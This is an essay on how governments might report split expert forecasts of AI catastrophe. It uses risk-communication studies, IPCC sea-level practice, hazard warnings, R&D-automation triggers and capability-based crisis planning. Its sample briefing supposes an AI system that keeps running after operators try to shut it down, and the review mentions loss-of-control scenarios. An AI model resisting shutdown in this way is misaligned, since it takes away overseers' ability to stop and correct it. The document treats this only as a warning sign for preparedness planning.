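Three studies in *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) compared two equally believable sources who contradicted each other with two who agreed on something equally uninformative but vague. People generally preferred the vague agreement and found the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspect the sources and forces people to disagree with at least one of them. But when the outcome was bad, preferences divided almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was highly probable, people preferred the conflict, perhaps because one source offered hope. The loss of credibility did not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad.

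Insurers deal with bad outcomes professionally, and they respond to conflicting estimates in mixed ways. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, found that 78 French actuaries charged more when probability estimates conflicted than when they were imprecise. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, ran a similar test with 80 insurance professionals in the United States. Each set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires that would cause $100,000 of damage per home. In the first version, two modelling firms both put the yearly chance at 1 percent. In the second, both gave a range of 0.5 to 2 percent. In the third, one firm said 0.5 percent and the other said 2 percent.

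On average, the insurers charged 25 percent more for the shared range than for the agreed 1 percent, and 30 percent more for the conflict. The difference between the range and the conflict was not statistically significant. For floods and hurricanes, the insurers charged more for the conflict than for the range, but again not significantly. For fires, they charged 8 percent less for the conflict, a significant difference.

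Averaging could explain much of the extra charge. The average of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, so an insurer who used it would charge 25 percent more than at 1 percent, even with no dislike of uncertainty. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they put the expected loss at $1,125, when 1.25 percent of $100,000 is $1,250. Averaging can't explain all of the extra charge, because the median premiums rose by at least 50 percent.

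The insurers' opinions of the firms are more relevant to AI. For fires, 58 percent agreed that both firms had done their work very well when the firms gave the same figure, but only 20 percent did when the figures conflicted. For floods and hurricanes, the differences were too small to be significant. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires and probably expect competent firms to agree about them. People may forgive experts for disagreeing about AI if they understand that nobody has comparable data on it.

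More recent experiments found that conflicting sources can regain credibility when people learn of their expertise. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) asked British and American adults to imagine two bloggers commenting on a new medicine, a gamble, a share or a pair of headphones. Either both bloggers gave the chance of success as 30 to 70 percent, or one said 30 and the other 70. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the credibility of the agreeing bloggers at 41 on average and that of the conflicting bloggers at 24. In a later experiment about the medicine, some participants learned only after their first rating that the two conflicting sources were doctors. Their average rating then rose from 39 to 55, about the same as the 54 they had given to the sources who agreed.

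This shows that credentials help, but not that they cancel the effect of conflict. The participants were comparing two doctors who disagreed with each other to two anonymous sources who agreed. When Zhu and colleagues described both pairs as doctors in another experiment, the pair who agreed kept an 11-point lead. The outcomes were also all desirable, and Smithson's results suggest that preferences differ for disasters.

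*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice), which covers 48 experiments, also found that disagreement can lower credibility. Most of the harmful effects came from experiments that portrayed scientists as disagreeing, and these portrayals never had a positive effect. *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (Smithson, Priest and colleagues, 2019) found that more pessimistic forecasts partly explain why people avoid both vague and conflicting information.

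None of this justifies presenting a split as a range. Someone who hears "between 1 and 50 percent" will reasonably assume that 20 percent is a typical view, and will not learn that research might settle the question. The experiments do suggest that officials who report a split should also explain why competent people disagree.

### Antarctic ice

The closest precedent for a split panel is the argument over how fast Antarctica will lose its ice. Like an AI catastrophe, a collapse there would be a single event with no measured earlier case, and warnings could change the outcome by leading people to cut emissions.

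Floating ice shelves along much of Antarctica's coast hold back the glaciers behind them. If warming destroyed a shelf, it could leave an ice cliff standing in the sea. Some researchers think a tall enough cliff would collapse under its own weight and expose a taller one behind it, so the retreat would keep itself going. They call this marine ice cliff instability. In 2016, a model that included it suggested that Antarctica alone could raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100 if emissions stayed high. Other specialists doubted the process would happen at all.

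The IPCC dealt with rapid ice loss differently in three successive reports. The ranges below are its "likely" ones for high emissions, and their starting periods differ slightly:

| Report | Sea-level rise by 2100 | Rapid Antarctic collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.52 to 0.98 metres | Could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2019 | 0.61 to 1.10 metres | Cliff mechanism left out of the range |
| 2021 | 0.63 to 1.01 metres | Separate case approaching 2 metres |

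*Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* compares the three reports and finds that their median values agree well and that observations since 2007 closely match the 2013 projections. That match is reassuring about the main range, but it is weak evidence about the cliffs, because even the worried researchers expected the fastest losses to come decades later.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC used a probability box instead of pooling the two camps. The box overlays the distributions from several methods and keeps the outermost edges. The main range included only the methods in which the IPCC had at least medium confidence. A second box added the model with collapsing cliffs and a survey of ice-sheet specialists that used Cooke's method. The IPCC drew the result as a separate dashed line and said it could not rule out sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 or 15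 metres by 2300.

The 2021 design used two boxes, which were meant to keep both the measurable and the unmeasurable uncertainty in view when other bodies adapted the numbers. Planners need simple figures, and *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* describes how regional reports and official guidance had simplified earlier IPCC projections. That review influenced the design.

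Under this approach, a hurried planner may still take 1.01 metres as the worst case, although a "likely" range can leave up to a one in three chance that the outcome falls outside it. The IPCC also described the separate case as both "low confidence" and "low likelihood". Low confidence means that the evidence is thin or experts disagree, while low likelihood means that the event will probably not happen. If the evidence is too thin to give a probability, it is hard to see how anyone knows that the probability is low.

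Wording may sway readers further. In experiments with 4,150 people, Juanchich and colleagues found that negative terms such as "unlikely" made people think scientists agreed less than terms such as "a small probability" did. The IPCC recommends such negative terms for low-probability outcomes. On the other hand, a 15-metre rise in sea level would put most of the Florida peninsula under water, and that picture is much easier to remember than a confidence label.

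Later research has supported the doubters. The high projections came from one model with a simple rule for when cliffs fail. In 2024 researchers put a rule based more closely on physics into three ice-sheet models and removed the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier, one of the most vulnerable in West Antarctica. The cliffs did not set off a runaway retreat this century in any of the models. Even when the researchers forced the glacier back to where its cliff would be taller, the ice thinned and sped up, which slowed the collapse.

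That result covers one region and one century, and it doesn't rule out fast losses by other routes, such as warm water melting the ice from below. But a pooled number would have hidden how such evidence could be used. The two camps disagreed about a mechanism that other researchers could test. Because the IPCC had kept cliff collapse out of its main range, a planner who had used that range had nothing to revise, and one who had prepared for 2 metres knew which assumption had become weaker.

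## Which weather and hazard practices would carry over to AI forecasts?

The IPCC kept the dangerous case for Antarctic ice separate. Weather services and hazard agencies have other practices that might help people who report AI forecasts, but each depends on some feature of storms, earthquakes or volcanoes that AI may not share.

### What to put in the forecast

Describing both outcomes instead of their average keeps people from preparing for something nobody expects, like the snowy city's 8.6-inch average. The practice suits cases where little lies between the two outcomes, but AI has many possible outcomes in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, thought a smaller AI disaster, one that does harm without ending humanity, was more likely than not by 2050. An AI forecast should describe the two extremes separately and include at least one serious but survivable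 outcome between them.

Giving each outcome a probability has the best experimental support of the ten practices, since nearly all the relevant studies that Ripberger and colleagues reviewed found benefits. But the probabilities also have to match how often the outcomes happen, which nobody can check for a one-off catastrophe. Even predictions of dates have a poor record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, cites an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines. The experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Numbers are still better than words such as "likely", provided that forecasters say whose estimate each number is and what it assumes, as in "the median of this panel, if nobody adds safeguards".

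In Zou and colleagues' experiments, showing individual forecasts helped people recognise a split. A chart of an expert panel's AI forecasts could show each member's answer as a dot, which would also reveal how many experts are in the middle. Readers may count the dots to get a probability, as they might with a weather ensemble, so the chart needs a caption saying that the dots are opinions. Its scale also needs to be chosen carefully, because it can determine whether opinion looks split.

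A probability is most useful to someone who can compare it with a threshold of their own, as winegrowers could with Météo-France's frost scale. They need to know what protection costs, how much they could lose and how well the protection works. A hospital can estimate all of this for an AI fault that blocks its patient records for a day. A minister considering licences for the largest AI systems cannot, because experts disagree about whether licences would prevent a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20 percent forecast tells a decision-maker little about whether a particular action would change the 20 percent. The cost-loss rule then needs two probabilities, p without the action and q with it, and acting pays when

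(p − q) × L > C

Suppose worried experts think a safeguard would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent, while sceptics think the cut would be from 1 to 0.5 percent. The worried experts should support the safeguard if it costs less than 5 percent of the loss from the catastrophe, and the sceptics only if it costs less than 0.5 percent. Panels could supply these figures by answering each question twice, with and without the safeguard.

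Separating the chance of an event from its severity is the easiest practice to transfer. The US Storm Prediction Center does this in its tornado outlooks, and it requires only a clear definition of each event. Without one, a minister could mistake the 10 percent from Saeri's panel for the chance of extinction. Dates need clear definitions too. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

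### When to update, and when to stop

Japan's Meteorological Agency published an update every evening of its 2024 advisory week, so people knew when to expect news. New evidence about a storm or an aftershock sequence arrives fairly regularly, but evidence about AI arrives in bursts. Four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and the International AI Safety Report published two extra updates that autumn because its annual schedule was too slow. Scheduled updates every three months would still work for AI forecasts if the forecasters also promised an extra one after a surprise.

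Before the asteroid 2024 YR4 proved harmless, NASA and ESA had said that further observations would probably rule out an impact, so nobody had to explain away the result. Saying in advance that nothing may happen works best when the forecast event has a date, as AI milestones do and an AI catastrophe does not. Suppose one group gives an 80 percent chance that AI will be able to replace human AI researchers by the end of 2027, and another gives 10 percent. If the date passes without it, the evidence favours the second group by 0.90/0.20, or 4.5 to 1, a much larger shift than ten years without a catastrophe gave in the earlier example. Forecasters should also explain beforehand that people would learn a lot from a missed milestone about the speed of progress but little about its danger.

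Ending alerts on a set date should not carry over to AI. It worked well in Japan because the extra risk fades after a large earthquake. The risk from AI probably grows as the systems become more capable, so an end date would lead people to think they were safe when nobody knew that. A panel could still put an expiry date on the forecast itself, such as 1 June, so that ministers don't quote two-year-old figures as current.

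Publishing a record of past accuracy would expose shading, but it requires many settled forecasts of the same kind. Those exist for AI progress over a year or two, and Sarma and colleagues want tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. They describe an earlier experiment in which both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on a mathematics test. Such records help people judge forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but they cannot show who is right about extinction, and a panel that publishes one should say so.

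### One official voice

A single official forecast keeps neighbouring states coordinated before a hurricane. This practice makes sense when one body has the best evidence, a long forecasting record and no stake in the answer. No such body exists for AI, where the companies have much of the best evidence but also the largest stake. An official AI forecast would also have to be some kind of compromise between experts who disagree about the basic mechanism.

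The studies of insurers and medical advice showed that experts lose some credibility when the public sees them disagree. One body could reduce that loss by publishing all the views together, with common definitions and an explanation of why competent people disagree. If an AI system ever causes an emergency, people will need a single set of instructions, so the hazard practice of issuing one would carry over unchanged.

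| Practice | Condition it depends on | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Describe both outcomes | Little probability between them | Use, with a middle outcome added |
| Give each a probability | Figures that match how often events happen | Use, as the opinion of a named group |
| Show individual forecasts | Members about equally likely to be right | Use, labelled as opinions |
| Tie probabilities to the user's threshold | Known cost, loss and effect of protection | Use for limited harms; for catastrophes, estimate the effect of each action too |
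| Separate chance from severity | Clear definitions | Use as it is |
| Announce the next update | Evidence that arrives on schedule | Use, with extra updates after surprises |
| Prepare people for a null outcome | An outcome with a date | Use for milestones; weak for catastrophes |
| End alerts on a set date | A danger that fades predictably | Don't use; put the date on the forecast |
| Publish a record of accuracy | Many settled forecasts of the same kind | Use for speed of progress only |
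| Speak with one official voice | One body with the best evidence and no stake | Don't use, except in an emergency; one publisher, several views |

### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues reach some of the same conclusions by drawing on military planning. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, highly consequential and hard to cope with. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts the same way and stop looking for one date to plan around. They also think disagreement is worth preserving if it is structured so that a minister can see whether experts differ about facts, models or values.

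This advice has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. A planner who ignores probability can't tell how much to spend on each scenario, and the argument that a disaster would do more harm than wasted preparation can justify almost any expense. They also list the harms of excessive caution, such as rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow and research that never happens. They would therefore start with measures that help whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring government staff who can test AI systems. Other measures should depend on the evidence relevant to each problem. A model that can help to design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it, so security measures have to respond to what a system can do in the laboratory. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, but a government must have the programmes ready.

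Language models from three AI companies wrote most of the review's text, and the human team directed the work and checked the references. Sarma and colleagues noticed no consistent slant in the models' errors, but they recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. Their advice rests more on argument than on data, so readers can judge it without trusting the models that drafted it.

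### Two triggers, checked

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that sets off an action or a revision of the forecast. Sarma and colleagues give as examples AI completing multiweek software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind the longer timelines.

AI had reached the software trigger, at least for some projects, by the month the review appeared. *MirrorCode*, a post for METR (Rein, April 2026), presented evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The full test followed in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In this test, an AI model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the copy must give the same output as the original. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic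 model, rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

The models may have seen some of these programs in training, although they also rebuilt several that they showed no sign of having memorised. Copying a finished program is also easier than writing one for customers whose requirements keep changing. The trigger doesn't specify how many projects must succeed, or of what kind. A government couldn't have used the best-known measure either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours, only two working days, are unreliable with the current tasks. A good trigger needs a measure that is still reliable at the level where the trigger is set.

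The research trigger is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much of the company's research AI performs. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of that work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that share was for August, up from under 1 percent in February. By August, AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely alone. Anthropic was about halfway to the trigger if "substantially automated" means that AI leads, and far past it if the term means that AI collaborates.

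The measurement also has a weak point, because Anthropic relied on its own models to make it. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, used Claude to study how much AI contributed to each, and used a separate Claude model to grade the result. The share is rising so fast that a government that checks once a year could miss the whole change. If it keeps growing by about 4 percentage points a month, it will pass 50 percent around February 2027. If the odds kept multiplying at the rate of the previous six months, it passed 50 percent in October 2026.

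#### A trigger in use

Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger of this kind. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power.

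In November several parties gave different answers about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. METR's central estimate of the speed-up was about two, right at the threshold. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. AP (2026) reported that development was around twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a fair central figure but leaves out the range, which falls on both sides of the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 9 November the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging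 Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction.

Outsiders can't settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers an August report, METR thought the July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. It also agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, so a model can cross a warning threshold without posing a high risk of catastrophe.

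In June 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency took less than three hours to announce that an earthquake had fallen short of its threshold. The agency takes its own ground measurements and has no stake in the result. AI triggers would work better if an outside body took the measurements and if their wording specified the test, the threshold and the person who decides.

Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy, and nobody can fully foresee the circumstances that determine the right response. But a trigger that requires no action is easy to ignore. Japan's rules offer a compromise, in which a large earthquake automatically starts an expert assessment and the experts then decide which advisory to issue. An AI trigger could likewise require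 a meeting and a published decision within two weeks, but leave the content of the decision open.

### Planning by capability

Knowing when to act is little help to a government that lacks the means to do so. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) begins with Britain's experience of pandemics. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not account for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argue against planning for the most likely scenario, since even that one probably won't happen as predicted. They say governments should instead ask which abilities would help in many different crises.

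They built a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid collecting only familiar stories, they picked three yes-or-no features for each class, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and looked for a scenario for every combination. Then they listed 65 abilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters judge whether the ability applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. Raters also score its effectiveness and its harm to others from 1 to 3.

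A government can then apply whichever decision rule it prefers. Under the "no-regret" rule, an ability counts in a scenario if it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects. Abilities are ranked by the number of scenarios in which they count. In a pilot, the ability to get institutions moving and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could stop the crisis. Under that rule, getting institutions moving qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model ranked first, at 32 percent.

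The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 abilities, and the researchers rated them themselves, each at most twice, so the ranking is only a demonstration. Every scenario in the library is a crisis, so the "no-regret" rule doesn't test whether an ability would be worth its cost if no crisis came. This matters little for the cheapest steps that Mengesha and colleagues recommend, which are to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and to check beforehand which companies and foreign regulators would take part in a response. Mengesha and colleagues set no triggers, so a government would need their list of abilities together with something like Sarma's signals.

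### A sample briefing

A half-page for a minister could combine these pieces. Every figure below is illustrative.

> **Advanced AI: risk of a catastrophe by 2050 (7 December 2026).** All figures are illustrative. The department drew 40 specialists by lot from people who had recently published AI research, and asked each for the chance that AI will cause more than a million deaths by 2050 if current policy continues. Eighteen of the 40 (45 percent) said 1 percent or less, because they expect companies to find and fix serious failures as they happen. Fourteen (35 percent) said 20 percent or more, because they expect AI to improve too quickly for companies to do that. Eight gave figures in between. These are opinions, and the share of experts on each side is not the chance of a catastrophe. Naming a lead department for AI emergencies and paying for independent tests of the strongest models would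 be worthwhile on both views, and would cost £30 million a year in total. Licences for the largest AI systems, at about £2 billion a year, would be worthwhile only on the second view. The department will bring options to the next review on 1 March 2027, though a winter without serious AI incidents would be little evidence of which group is right. It will reassess within two weeks if independent testers find that AI leads more than half of the research at any major company, or if an AI system keeps running after its operators try to shut it down. It would be less concerned if testers found that progress had slowed to its 2024 pace.

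The rule with two probabilities shows why the steps fall where they do. At £2 million per life, close to the New Zealand figure, a million deaths would cost £2 trillion. The tests and the lead department would cost £720 million over 24 years. If they cut the sceptics' 1 percent risk by only a tenth, the expected saving would be 0.001 × £2 trillion, or £2 billion, well above their cost. Licences would cost £48 billion. Removing the sceptics' risk completely would save only £20 billion on average, but cutting the worried group's 20 percent risk by a quarter would save £100 billion.

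The result of this sum depends heavily on how the catastrophe is defined. If the department had asked about human extinction, the loss would be thousands of times larger, and nearly any precaution that slightly lowered the risk would pass on either view. Sarma and colleagues warn about this runaway argument, and it is a good reason to state the severity in the first line.

### Objections

Presenting two views side by side can suggest that they have equal support. In 2025 a broadcaster turned the Alaskan observatory's "equally likely" scenarios into a 50 percent chance of an eruption, so readers do assume a split when nobody gives one. Stating what share of experts holds each view prevents the most serious misreadings, and if 38 of the 40 specialists had agreed, the briefing should have led with that. But the proportions depend on who is asked. A summit of safety specialists and a survey of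 conference authors would give very different ones, which is why the sample briefing states how the department chose its panel. Presenting two views could also suggest separate camps when opinion is really continuous. Reporting the eight experts in the middle helps prevent that impression, and a chart of all 40 answers would do so better.

Another complaint is that a figure such as 20 percent looks like a measurement. Words are no safer, because one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 20 percent and another 1 percent. A better safeguard is to check how far the figures could move before the advice changes. In the sample, the £30 million programme would still be worthwhile if the sceptics' estimate were 0.4 percent, while an estimate of 10 percent from the worried group would barely justify licences. Reporting this would show the minister which number to question. The objection is stronger for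 extinction by 2100, where the public's answers depended heavily on the format of the question, so a briefing should give no more than the order of magnitude for that outcome.

Forecasts should include the harmless view, even though a minister who wants to do nothing will sometimes quote it. If it were left out, its supporters would point out the omission, and every quiet year would look like a failed prediction. Waiting can also be the right choice, as it was for the snowy city, unless protection takes too long to build. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest timelines are correct, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. The sample therefore recommends that the minister begin the cheap, slow work now and delay only the decision on licences, for 12 weeks.
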